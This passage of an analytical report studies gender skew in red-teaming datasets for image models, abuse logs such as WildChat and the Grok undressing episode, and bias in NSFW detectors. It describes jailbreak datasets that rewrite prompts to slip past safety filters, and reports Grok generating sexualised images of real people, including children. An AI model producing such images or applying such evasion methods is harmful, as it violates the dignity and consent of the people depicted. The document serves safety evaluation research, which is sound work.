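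Rastogi and colleagues found that prompts from this dataset refer to women and girls nearly twice as often as to men and boys. Participants may have had the task's wording in mind, or their own idea of who suffers from harmful images. They may also have discovered that the models handled women worse. Someone who gets a sexualised picture from a harmless prompt about a woman has found what the organisers wanted, and has a reason to submit more prompts like it. In that case, the skew starts from a real weakness in the models, but its size depends on how often people repeated a successful idea.

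A few active participants can also skew a small dataset. Bavalatti and colleagues include 924 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, so one person who wrote 90 of them would account for about a tenth. Their review does not break participants down by gender, country or number of submissions. If the data included anonymous contributor IDs, an analyst could count the people who wrote about women instead of the prompts about women, so that a few prolific contributors would have little effect on the result.

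### Keeping only what a detector flags

As a final step, many dataset makers keep only the prompts that led to unsafe images. If a program decides which images are unsafe, its errors affect which people the remaining prompts describe.

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 candidate prompts about women and 1,000 about men. Each prompt produces one image, and 200 images in each group are unsafe. A detector catches 90% of the unsafe images in each group, but it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless images of women and only 5% of the harmless images of men.

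| | Prompts about women | Prompts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe images that the detector flags | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless images that the detector flags | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Prompts that the team keeps | 340 | 220 |

Women are the subject of half the candidate prompts and half the unsafe images, but 61% of the prompts the team keeps (340 of 560). Of the kept prompts, 47% of those about women are there by mistake, compared with 18% of those about men. If testers used the same detector, a model that produced only safe images from these prompts would still seem unsafe, especially on the prompts about women.

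A second check can correct some of this if it makes different mistakes. Running another detector with the same error rates but independent errors on the 560 images would leave 194 prompts about women and 164 about men, reducing the share of women to 54%. Rerunning the first detector would change nothing. Real detectors are often trained on similar data and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would probably fall between these two results.

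Even a perfect detector would not make the selection neutral, because the image model produces nudity more often for some nationalities than for others. Schramowski and colleagues marked an I2P prompt as "hard" if at least half of its images were inappropriate. Applied to the 50 country prompts, with nudity as the criterion, this rule would keep "japanese body" and drop any country near the average of 35%. Certain nationalities would then be heavily overrepresented among the surviving prompts, although the original set had one prompt for each country.

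I2P contains both hard and easy prompts. For each prompt, the file lists the percentage of Stable Diffusion's images that a nudity detector flagged, and later researchers can use this number to select a subset. Such a subset depends on what one model from 2022 generated and what one detector classified as nudity. A paper that reports results "on I2P" therefore needs to state which prompts it used.

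### Reusing older datasets

P4D comes from a project that searched for prompts that still get harmful pictures from safeguarded image models. Its scores for variety in wording and meaning are so close to I2P's that the two files may contain largely the same prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts in the pool | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
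| I2P | 4,522 | 0.126 | 0.455 | 0.623 | 0.803 |
| P4D | 4,467 | 0.128 | 0.461 | 0.632 | 0.803 |
| ART | 6,571 | 0.086 | 0.348 | 0.485 | 0.823 |
| MMA Diffusion | 812 | 0.393 | 0.921 | 0.997 | 0.652 |

ART also consists of prompts from public websites, but its scores differ clearly from those of the other two. MMA Diffusion is a set of altered prompts with extremely varied wording, partly because the set is small. If P4D consisted mainly of heavily altered prompts, it would probably contain more unusual strings and score higher than I2P for single words. Its actual score suggests that most of the file is ordinary user text.

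P4D has 4,467 prompts, close to the 4,720 missing from the language table by Bavalatti and colleagues. If they removed duplicates before detecting the languages, and nearly all of P4D was already in I2P, this would explain most of the gap.

None of this proves that the files overlap. Two separate samples of about 4,500 prompts from Lexica would also have similar scores, and the 4,720 prompts may be missing for some other reason. Both files are public, so it is easy to test for overlap directly by converting all the prompts to lower case, removing the punctuation and counting how many P4D prompts also occur in I2P. A search for near-identical prompts would find those with small changes.

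If most of P4D matches, about 4,500 prompts appear in the pool twice. This would barely affect the share of "woman" in the whole pool, since the two datasets together make up 7.5% of it. It would matter more when checking whether a word is overrepresented in each of the eight datasets, because P4D would repeat the result for I2P.

Datasets can also share a source even if they have no prompts in common. I2P, Tox1K and the unsafe prompts that Meng and colleagues used to train their safeguard all come from Lexica. The safeguard reduced the unsafe rate on I2P from 27% to 7%, but some of this reduction may be due to its training on prompts written in the style of Lexica's users. Likewise, if "woman" turned out to be common in all three sets, this would be one finding about Lexica rather than three independent findings about harmful images.

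Rewritten prompts also keep the people described in the originals, because MMA Diffusion and SneakyPrompt both start from explicit prompts and change the wording but not the meaning. MMA Diffusion also removes words that filters treat as sensitive. "Woman" is probably not one of them, and it may well stand out more once the explicit words are gone.

A team that adapts an existing dataset may also keep its definition of harm. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed got their datasets for chat models by writing prompts from scratch, adapting existing datasets or drawing on people's conversations with AI systems. Definitions of harm vary a great deal between datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, harm is whatever human raters judged to be harmful. In AdvBench, it is output that violates a model's safety constraints. In BeaverTails, it is tied to successful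 jailbreaks and unsafe answers, and in HarmBench, it is defined by a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm.

As Alvarado Garcia and colleagues summarise them, none of the four definitions specifies who suffers the harm. The person who writes a prompt about harassment decides whether the victim is a woman, a teenager or nobody in particular, and a team that reuses the prompt also reuses that choice. The interviews also suggest that a practitioner's academic background influences whether they see red teaming as exploration or as classification. Someone who sees it as classification may be satisfied once every category has enough prompts, even if the same kind of victim appears in all of them.

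## What do people really ask for, and whom does the harm reach?

A dataset that mentions women far more often than men may be accurate if women are just as prominent in real requests or among real victims. Requests and victims need separate evidence because a request may have no victim. Someone who asks for a portrait of a woman in a garden harms nobody, and someone who asks for a nude picture of an invented adult may break a company's rules without hurting anyone in particular. But if someone uploads a photo of a classmate and asks a model to undress her, the classmate is a victim. Prompt logs can show how often people make such requests, but finding out who is harmed requires information about the people in the pictures.

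### Ordinary prompts about people

DiffusionDB is a collection of 14 million images that people made with Stable Diffusion on Discord, along with the 1.8 million different prompts behind them. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, searched the prompts for "female", "woman", "girl" and "gal", and for "male", "man", "boy" and "guy". They left out prompts that combined these words, because those might describe groups. Of the remaining matches, 67.8% described women and 32.2% described men.

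The paper describes the study as covering 1.8 million prompts about men and women, but that is the size of the whole DiffusionDB collection, including prompts that mention no people. The paper's counts of 1,606,013 for women and 779,200 for men add up to more than 1.8 million, so they are probably counts of images. If so, only about 17% of the images in DiffusionDB came from prompts with words for one gender.

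The ratio is almost the same as the one Rastogi and colleagues found in Adversarial Nibbler. The two teams counted different things, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, people trying to provoke harmful pictures seem to have mentioned women about as often, relative to men, as people who simply wanted pictures. That makes it less likely that the competition added much skew. DiffusionDB would also be a good comparison for I2P, since both sets of prompts came from Stable Diffusion's Discord users.

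To find the words typical of each gender, Asadchy and Schich weighted every word by TF-IDF, a score that rises with a word's frequency in one prompt and falls if many other prompts contain it. They then trained a classifier to predict gender from the weighted words, using equal numbers of prompts about women and men. It correctly classified 80% of the prompts about men and 75% of those about women, though these numbers may be provisional because the paper still contains a note to update them. Words that pointed to women included "beautiful", "sexy", "pretty", "bikini" and "lips", and words that pointed to men included "masculine", "handsome", "beard", "jaw" and "old".

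Words for women's bodies and looks are common even in prompts that were not chosen for being harmful. Prompts about women also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for such words. A dataset of ordinary users' prompts could therefore describe women's bodies more than men's, even if it included equal numbers of women and men.

The choice of search words affected the results. The actress Gal Gadot is among the top terms for women and the painter Guy Denning is among those for men, probably because "gal" and "guy" are on the search lists. A prompt for a harbour at dusk in Denning's style would count as a picture of a man. A prompt that gives only an actress's surname would not count, and neither would one written in Spanish. DiffusionDB's users were early adopters, probably young and technically skilled, and the data does not include their gender.

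### Pictures in a public gallery

Civitai is a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 40.6 million images posted there between November 2022 and December 2024. The site gives each image one of five ratings, loosely based on film ratings, and they counted every image rated above PG, the lowest, as NSFW.

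| Month | Images | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3,451 | 0.12 |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 0.51 |
| December 2023 | 661,746 | 0.56 |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 0.73 |
| July 2024 | 3,518,577 | 0.81 |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 0.80 |

The 12% at the start comes from a month with only 419 NSFW images. The share reached half by February 2023 and stayed near that level for most of the year. The main rise came between late 2023 and mid-2024. From December 2023 to December 2024, the number of NSFW images rose about twelvefold, while the number of other, harmless images rose about fourfold.

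Wagner and Cetinic used a program to estimate the gender and age of the people in a sample of 40,636 images from the site. It found 6.24 women for every man, with an average estimated age of 23.7 for the women and 31.2 for the men. About 85% of the images of women were NSFW, compared with 74% of those of men. These figures imply about 7.2 women per man in the NSFW images and 3.4 in the rest, so sexual content increases the imbalance but accounts for only part of it.

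These counts are of pictures, which can be more sexual than the requests behind them. When Wagner and Cetinic gave Civitai's ten most popular full models the single word "woman", most of the results were nude, while "man" often produced someone in professional clothes. So some of the NSFW images on Civitai may come from users who never asked for nudity.

People also choose which pictures to post. Civitai users can reward each other with a virtual currency, and Wagner and Cetinic cite earlier research showing that NSFW images on the site attract more engagement. Someone who makes ten landscapes and one nude may post only the nude. The ratings are uncertain too, since they come partly from automatic classifiers that wrongly mark images of women as explicit more often than images of men.

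About 80% of new images on Civitai are rated NSFW, so a team testing models for such a site has good reason to include many sexual prompts. By that standard, the 49% share of sexual prompts in the pool that Bavalatti and colleagues assembled is not excessive. The same share would be harder to defend for an image tool in office software, where people may want mostly charts and stock photos.

Civitai also hosted tools for imitating real people. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 adapters (small files that adjust a model to a particular style or subject) flagged as copying an identifiable person, about 15% of all adapters. They identified 8,243 of those people. Actors were the most common group for both genders, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. An adapter that copies an actor's face can make film posters as well as pornography, so the people identified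 are possible targets, not confirmed victims. The site later banned content that depicts real people.

### What people type to a chatbot

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a log of about a million real conversations with OpenAI's chat models, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. People got free access in return for agreeing to let the researchers publish their conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic, and 88.51% of those were sexual, or about one in nineteen of all user messages.

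The 88.51% figure depends heavily on the tool, whose categories in the WildChat analysis are harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. No category covers fraud or hacking, so a request for help breaking into a bank account could go unflagged. The figure therefore can't show whether AdvBench and HarmBench are right to concentrate on stealing and hacking.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a second tool, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of the users' messages. Only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. When the team checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. If none of the messages that only Detoxify caught were sexual, the sexual share of everything flagged would drop from 88.51% to about 51%. The true figure is probably higher, because Detoxify also flagged sexual content more often than any other kind. Its margin was much smaller, though. It flagged sexual content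 less than twice as often as insults, while OpenAI's tool flagged it more than eight times as often as harassment.

A few persistent users can also make a topic look more popular than it is. The most common jailbreak prompt in WildChat, a template for sexual stories, appears 3,903 times, but only 211 users sent it, about 18 times each on average. The template includes a standing instruction about how to present female characters, so every copy adds the same gendered words to the log, much as a captioning program repeats its stock phrases.

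WildChat's users were also an unusual group. They found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, or through links on Reddit, and could use it without an account. Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. In a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real conversations, OpenAI's tool flagged 3.08% of user messages, about half the rate in WildChat.

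The study does not report how many of the sexual messages involve women. A flagged message also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, since a sexual story about two invented adults has no victim. WildChat therefore supports including many sexual requests in a dataset for chat models, but not making them disproportionately about women.

### Grok and photos of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could study abuse of real people on a scale that is usually hidden.

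*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. A Google model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. The report found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Women made up 74% of all the people in the sample. By this count, about 60% of the women and 40% of the men were in minimal attire.

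Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The reporters analysed 525,000 of the later images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

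The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That figure combines women, men and children, so it is not the share of images that sexualise women. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children.

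Among requesters in Bouchaud's sample whose profile picture showed a face, 83.1% appeared to be men, and first names gave nearly the same result. But fewer than a third had such a picture or name, and the rest may differ. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The public figures who appeared most often were all men, including Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Cristiano Ronaldo. Counting famous names would therefore misrepresent who was in the images.

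In Bouchaud's word cloud of the requests, "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" stand out. Users don't need to write "woman", because the photo already shows whom they mean. A word count that leaves out pronouns, as the one by Bavalatti and colleagues probably did, could miss the clearest sign of gender in these requests.

Broader statistics on deepfakes, realistic AI-made pictures or videos of real people, support the same conclusion, but they are based on less evidence than they seem to be. Wagner and Cetinic report that women are 99% of the victims of deepfake videos, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 99% of deepfake content targets women and girls. Both took the number from the same 2023 report by the company Home Security Heroes, so it is one piece of evidence. The two claims also differ, because the first is about victims and the second is about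 content. Conger and colleagues report that one large deepfake forum hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven per person. If a few women appear in hundreds of videos each, women's share of the videos will be higher than their share of the victims.

### Men as targets

For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a research organisation, collected requests that users sent to Grok during one hour on 7 January 2026. Of these, 1,168 concerned pictures of women and 457 concerned pictures of men, so men were the targets in 28% of cases.

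CIR classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, and 66% of those about men. That is roughly 1,145 requests about women and 302 about men, so women were the targets of 79% of the sexualised requests. Bouchaud's figure, based on images rather than requests, was close to this at 81%.

By contrast, men were the targets of 87% of the remaining requests, which were abusive but not sexual (about 155 requests, compared with 23 about women). Users asked Grok to make men look fat, gross or childish, or to turn them into terrorists and other ethnic caricatures. Sexual requests about men also often involved ridicule, such as putting them in feminine clothes.

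The sample covers a single hour, and CIR found the requests by keyword. If most of the keywords were about clothing, the analysts would have missed much of the non-sexual abuse, and the balance between men and women could be different in what they missed. Still, a dataset whose only degrading images are sexual pictures of women would leave out most of what men faced in this sample.

Researchers also can't use public posts on X to measure sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more, because these threats usually arrive in private messages. The pictures may also be real ones that the victim sent. Boys and men may make up a much larger share of sextortion victims than of the people in the Grok images, so researchers would need separate figures to estimate the gender ratio.

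### The same words with and without consent

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a realistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate combines altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. It would probably also include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, which he chose to post.

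Reading the prompts would help only a little, because the same words could come from a swimwear designer who wants a bikini on an invented model, a woman who wants one in her own holiday photo, or a stranger who wants one in a graduation photo that she posted. The text doesn't show whose picture it is or whether the woman in it agreed.

A request can also lead to a serious violation without containing a sexual word or a word for an intimate part of the body. AI Forensics gives the example of an AI-generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A filter that looks for body-related words would let this request through, even though it would block the swimwear designer's.

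Context can reveal some of what a prompt's words leave out. On X, 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok were under somebody else's post. That figure includes harmless questions, so it doesn't prove abuse. But a request to undress the person in somebody else's photo is much more suspicious than the same request about one's own photo. Text-only image-prompt datasets can't represent this difference.

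### How much of the skew does this support?

| Source | Count | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Asadchy and Schich | Prompts with words for one gender | 68% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | People in Civitai images | 86% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | People in NSFW Civitai images | about 88% |
| Bouchaud | People in Grok images | 74% |
| Bouchaud | People in minimal attire in Grok images | 81% |
| CIR | Targets of sexualised Grok requests | about 79% |
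| CIR | Targets of other degrading Grok requests | about 13% |

Good evidence supports a ratio of about four women to one man in sexual images of real people. Bouchaud and CIR found nearly the same proportion using different methods, and both studied pictures or requests that mostly involved real photos. But their evidence covers only one chatbot over two weeks, largely in English, during a craze that Musk's own post had encouraged. The amount of abuse also changed quickly. AI Forensics found that images of people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% of Grok's images on X by 13–14 January, after the company restricted the feature.

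Suppose a dataset of sexual prompts has nine women for every man. Women outnumber men by 2.1 to one in ordinary prompts, so part of the skew would be there even if nobody were looking for harm. The Grok figures support roughly another doubling, to a little over four to one. A further factor of about two would remain, and the obvious place to look for its cause is how the team collected the prompts. A team that tests models for Civitai's users could justify about seven to one by the pictures those users post, but that would be an argument about demand rather than about who is harmed, since many of those pictures don't show real people.

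None of this evidence supports a strong skew towards women in prompts about violence, self-harm or crime. For these prompts, the two-to-one ratio in ordinary prompts is a reasonable starting point until figures on the victims of each harm are available. For ridicule and ethnic caricature, the small CIR sample suggests that men should be in the majority.

The case for including more women in a dataset also doesn't justify adding more prompts that use the word "woman". Most prompts in SafeGenExplicit56k describe a sexual picture from scratch, while Grok's users gave short instructions to change a photo of a real person. A model could refuse all of the dataset's descriptions and still undress the woman in a photo when a user refers to her only as "her".

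## Do the detectors and raters that score images treat women and men alike?

Several of the figures on women in sexual images depend on programs that classify images as sexual or not. Dataset makers also often use such detectors to select which prompts to keep. If a detector wrongly flags images of women more often than images of men, it will exaggerate women's share of harmful images even when the image model treats both alike. Human raters could cause a similar problem if their judgements depend on who they are.

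### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most NSFW detectors are classifiers trained on labelled images. They give each new image a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the detector sets the threshold for counting an image as unsafe. At a threshold of 0.7, a beach photo that scores 0.72 counts as unsafe and one that scores 0.69 counts as safe. A lower threshold catches more explicit images but also flags more harmless ones.

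*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tests three detectors that researchers use to clean datasets or check generated images. NSFW-CNN scores each image in five categories, such as "neutral" and "porn", and flags it if the porn score is above 0.7. CLIP-classifier feeds the vector that CLIP computes for an image to a small network trained on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, and also uses a threshold of 0.7.

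CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. It compares an image's vector with the vectors of 17 written concepts and flags the image if it is close enough to any of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes this detector as its safety checker and returns a black square in place of a flagged image. Its developers released the concepts' vectors but not their wording.

### Detectors with gendered labels

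Other detectors look for particular parts of the body. One is NudeNet, a free program whose current version has 18 labels, according to its developer, notAI-tech. Five labels apply only to women, three apply only to men, and the other ten, such as exposed feet or covered buttocks, apply to anyone. Both genders have labels for the face, exposed breasts and exposed genitals, but only women have labels for covered breasts and covered genitals.

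The tester decides which NudeNet labels count as unsafe. A tester who counts exposed female breasts but not male ones will fail an image of a topless woman and pass one of a topless man. Many people would accept that rule, and if the tester intended it, the different verdicts are not errors. But a tester who also wants to catch pictures of people in underwear can count the labels for covered female body parts and will find no equivalent for men. Two teams that choose different labels can run the same version of NudeNet on the same images and report quite different unsafe rates for women.

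Labels can also contain a judgement. For an older version of NudeNet, notAI-tech described one class as "Provocative, but covered Genitalia; Female". Someone had to decide which clothed women looked provocative, and the program learned from those decisions. *Nudity Detection*, from the commercial provider Sightengine, describes a class for female underwear and lingerie that includes women wearing men's underwear, so whether a pair of boxer shorts belongs in the class depends on the wearer's sex.

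### What the audits found

To measure false positives, Leu and colleagues needed safe images of people. They took about 11,000 from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection of web images, and about 11,600 from MSCOCO, a collection of mostly everyday scenes. Earlier researchers had paid people to label the gender they perceived in these images. The team used only images in which everyone had the same gender label, and counted every flag as a false positive.

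*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other detectors on 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt. It counted artistic nudity as safe, so every flag was again a false positive.

| Audit | Detector | Images | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leu and colleagues | NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.2% | 0.2% |
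| Leu and colleagues | NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Leu and colleagues | CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Leu and colleagues | CLIP-classifier | MSCOCO | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Leu and colleagues | CLIP-distance | GCC | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Leu and colleagues | CLIP-distance | MSCOCO | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Riccio and colleagues | NudeNet | Nudes in art | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Riccio and colleagues | Private Detector | Nudes in art | 7.7% | 4.5% |
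| Riccio and colleagues | OpenNSFW2 | Nudes in art | 35.0% | 35.7% |

CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men. The rates by gender account for only about 795 of the 834 GCC images it flagged, but even if the other 39 all showed men, the rate for men would be only 1.2%. The classifier flagged one of 11,685 images without people, so its errors are mostly on images of people, and mostly of women. CLIP-distance, the detector inside Stable Diffusion, had a much smaller gap on GCC and almost none on MSCOCO.

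Leu and colleagues masked random parts of an image and recorded how CLIP-classifier's score changed. The score depended mainly on faces, especially women's. In one image it depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing far more skin. Many of the few men the detectors flagged had features that people associate with femininity. A classifier could easily learn to rely on these cues from training data in which most explicit images show women.

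The gap may not come from gender alone, because the women and men in these images were doing different things. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) labelled the GCC images that the audit used and found that 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were doing sports. Posed photos may include more close-ups, party dresses and swimwear. Age could also matter, since CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of the GCC images of people aged 15 to 29 and only 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. If the women in GCC are younger than the men, age explains some of the gender gap, but the audit did not analyse age and gender together.

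The art study avoids part of this problem because both the women and the men are nude. Its gaps are much smaller. NudeNet flagged women about 1.5 times as often as men, and Private Detector, a program from the dating company Bumble, flagged them 1.7 times as often. Differences in clothing might therefore explain much of the gap in web images. But the two audits have no detector in common, so differences between detectors could also explain why the art study's gaps are smaller.

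Both gaps in the art study are statistically significant and fairly consistent across the six periods into which Riccio and colleagues divided the art. NudeNet flagged women more often in all six periods, and Private Detector did so in five, with a tie in the sixth. OpenNSFW2, a version of Yahoo's detector, flagged women more often in three periods and men more often in the other three. Its error rates for women and men are about equal, but it wrongly flags over a third of the art.

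Private Detector has a lower false positive rate on art than NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, partly because it misses more nudity in general. On 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, it caught 72.2%, while NudeNet caught 95.8% and OpenNSFW2 caught 94.7%.

Whether flagging a nude is an error depends on the tester's rules. It is an error for Riccio and colleagues, who were studying the censorship of artists, but a company that forbids all nudity would consider it correct. Under that company's rules, NudeNet's 8.3% and 5.5% would be the shares of nudes it catches, and the main problem would be that it misses over 90% in both groups.

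### Is it the generator or the checker?

Testers can choose photographs and paintings that they know to be safe, but a flag on a generated image may mean either that the image model produced something sexual or that the detector made a mistake. This ambiguity affects a test by Garcia and colleagues, who gave 4,614 GCC captions to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated one image for each. The safety checker flagged 36 of the images. Women were the subject of 35.04% of the original photos but 51.61% of the flagged images.

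The team concluded that gender was an important factor, but could not say how. Stable Diffusion might produce more sexual images from captions of women's photos, or the checker might flag images of women more readily. The experiment recorded only the checker's results, which would look the same under either explanation. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to judge the images independently, which would take about an hour for 36 images.

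The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the two percentages were apparently calculated on different bases. No whole number out of 36 gives 51.61%, but 16 out of 31 does, so the calculation apparently left out five flagged images, probably ones whose original photos didn't show only women or only men. The 35.04% includes such photos, since it is 1,617 photos of women out of all 4,614. Without them, there are 1,617 photos of women and 1,950 of men, so women make up 45%. The fair comparison would then be 45% with 52%, and 16 women out of 31 is only about two more than expected, well within the range of chance.

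A checker that flags women slightly more often than men would be enough to cause this difference. In the later audit by Leu and colleagues, the checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 flagged women in GCC photos 1.35 times as often as men. If it did the same with generated images, women would make up 45% of the images but 53% of the flagged ones, even if Stable Diffusion treated the captions identically. This estimate is rough because the checker flagged 4.7% of the GCC photos in that audit but only 0.8% of the images generated from captions.

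### Correcting for detector errors

A tester who knows how often a detector errs can calculate how much its errors distort a result. Let t be the true share of unsafe images in a group and F the false positive rate. Let S be the detector's sensitivity, the share of unsafe images that it flags. The share of all images that it flags is then

f = t × S + (1 − t) × F

The share of images that a detector flags, f, combines the unsafe images it catches and the safe images it flags by mistake. Suppose an image model produces unsafe images for 10% of prompts about women and the same share of prompts about men. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the unsafe images in both groups and has NudeNet's false positive rates from the art study, 8.3% for women and 5.5% for men. For women, f = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.083, or 16.5%. For men, f = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.055, or 14.0%. A reader would conclude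 that the model is worse for women, but the whole difference comes from the detector. With CLIP-classifier's rates for GCC, f would be 25.7% for women and 9.6% for men.

The distortion grows in relative terms as the model becomes safer, because a larger share of the flags are mistakes. If only 1% of the images in each group are unsafe, a detector with the NudeNet rates would flag 9.1% of the images of women and 6.3% of those of men. The rate for women is then 44% higher than the rate for men, compared with 18% before. A developer who removes most of the sexual output may therefore find that the relative gap between women and men seems to have widened.

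Counting by prompt instead of by image also widens the gap. If each prompt has two harmless images and the errors are independent, false positive rates of 8.3% and 5.5% per image become 15.9% and 10.7% per prompt.

To recover the true share, the tester solves the formula for t:

t = (f − F) / (S − F)

For the women in the first example, this gives (0.1647 − 0.083) / (0.9 − 0.083) = 0.1. For the men, it gives (0.1395 − 0.055) / (0.9 − 0.055) = 0.1, so the difference between the two groups disappears. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

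The correction needs accurate error rates, and those depend heavily on the kind of image. NudeNet flagged 8.0% of the WikiArt nudes but 34.7% of a second set of art, 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored. Suppose it flags 30% of a model's images, with a sensitivity of 90%. With the false positive rate from WikiArt, the corrected share is about 27%. With the rate from the censored works, it is −8.5%, which is impossible and so shows that a rate is wrong. But a rate from the wrong kind of image can also produce a plausible share, with no sign of the error.

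The evidence has a bigger gap on sensitivity. Leu and colleagues did not measure it, partly because of the ethical problem of downloading and keeping explicit images. Riccio and colleagues measured it but did not separate women from men. If a detector caught 95% of unsafe images of women and 85% of those of men, a tester who assumed 90% for both would misestimate how often each group's images are unsafe. With a true share of 10% in each group, the estimates would be 10.6% for women and 9.4% for men.

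Sampling error also makes the corrected share for men uncertain. The WikiArt set has only about 630 male nudes, roughly a quarter of the number of female ones, so the 95% interval around the 5.5% for men runs from about 3.7% to 7.3%. This alone would put the corrected share anywhere between 8% and 12%. The correction also becomes unstable if S is close to F, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. If S and F are equal, the detector flags safe and unsafe images equally often, and no calculation can recover the true share.

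The best remedy is for testers to measure the rates on their own images. They can label a random sample by hand, with enough safe and unsafe images of both women and men. To estimate a false positive rate of about 8% to within two percentage points, they need around 700 safe images each of women and men.

### Measuring skin instead

Researchers can also check a detector by comparing it with a measure that has different weaknesses. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of reward models, which are programs that score how good an image is. Developers use these scores to choose between images or to improve an image model. One reward model, PickScore, was trained on images that users had preferred.

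The team had image models make full-body pictures of men and women in ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A program then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, so that the reward model's score went up. The team compared the pictures before and after with an NSFW detector and a skin exposure ratio:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

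Each term is the area of the picture that a segmentation program assigns to that part of the person. If the program finds 20,000 pixels of body skin, 5,000 of face, 60,000 of clothing and 15,000 of hair, the ratio is 20,000 out of 100,000, or 0.2. The face doesn't count as exposed skin, because otherwise every portrait would score high.

With PickScore, the share of pictures that the detector flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that NSFW detectors may flag certain bodies more than others, so it matters that both measures rose more for women.

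A higher false positive rate for women would not explain the result by itself. If a detector's error rates stay the same, the change in the flagged share equals the change in the true share, t, multiplied by (S − F), where S is the detector's sensitivity and F is its false positive rate. The initial false positives cancel out, and a higher F makes the measured increase slightly smaller. To create the whole difference between 19 and 7 points, the detector would have to miss most of the sexualised pictures of men. The skin measure makes this unlikely because it counts a man's bare chest in the same way as a woman's.

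However, the error rates may change. The new pictures could include more borderline cases, such as swimwear, which the detector might flag more readily on women. The skin ratio is also flawed, since long hair lowers it and a swimmer at a competition would score very high. It measures how much of the body is visible, which is only loosely related to whether a picture is sexual, let alone harmful.

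### Do human raters agree?

People disagree about which images are harmful, so the hand labels that testers treat as the truth may depend on who gives them. Rastogi and colleagues studied this disagreement with DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received at least 20 to 30 ratings. Raters scored how harmful a pair was to them personally, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

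The selection of pairs affects how far the results apply. The team took 300 pairs with sexually explicit images, 250 with violent ones and 450 with biased ones, usually 50 for each combination of harm and topic. It favoured pairs on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed, so disagreement is more common in DIVE than it would be in a random sample.

Few of the prompts are openly sexual, as in Adversarial Nibbler generally. Terms for gender appear 185 times and terms for ethnicity 129 times. Terms for the body appear only 15 times, although 300 of the images are explicit. Black people are mentioned disproportionately often compared with other ethnic groups. Mentions of old age, wealth and disability are rare, and no prompt refers to non-binary people.

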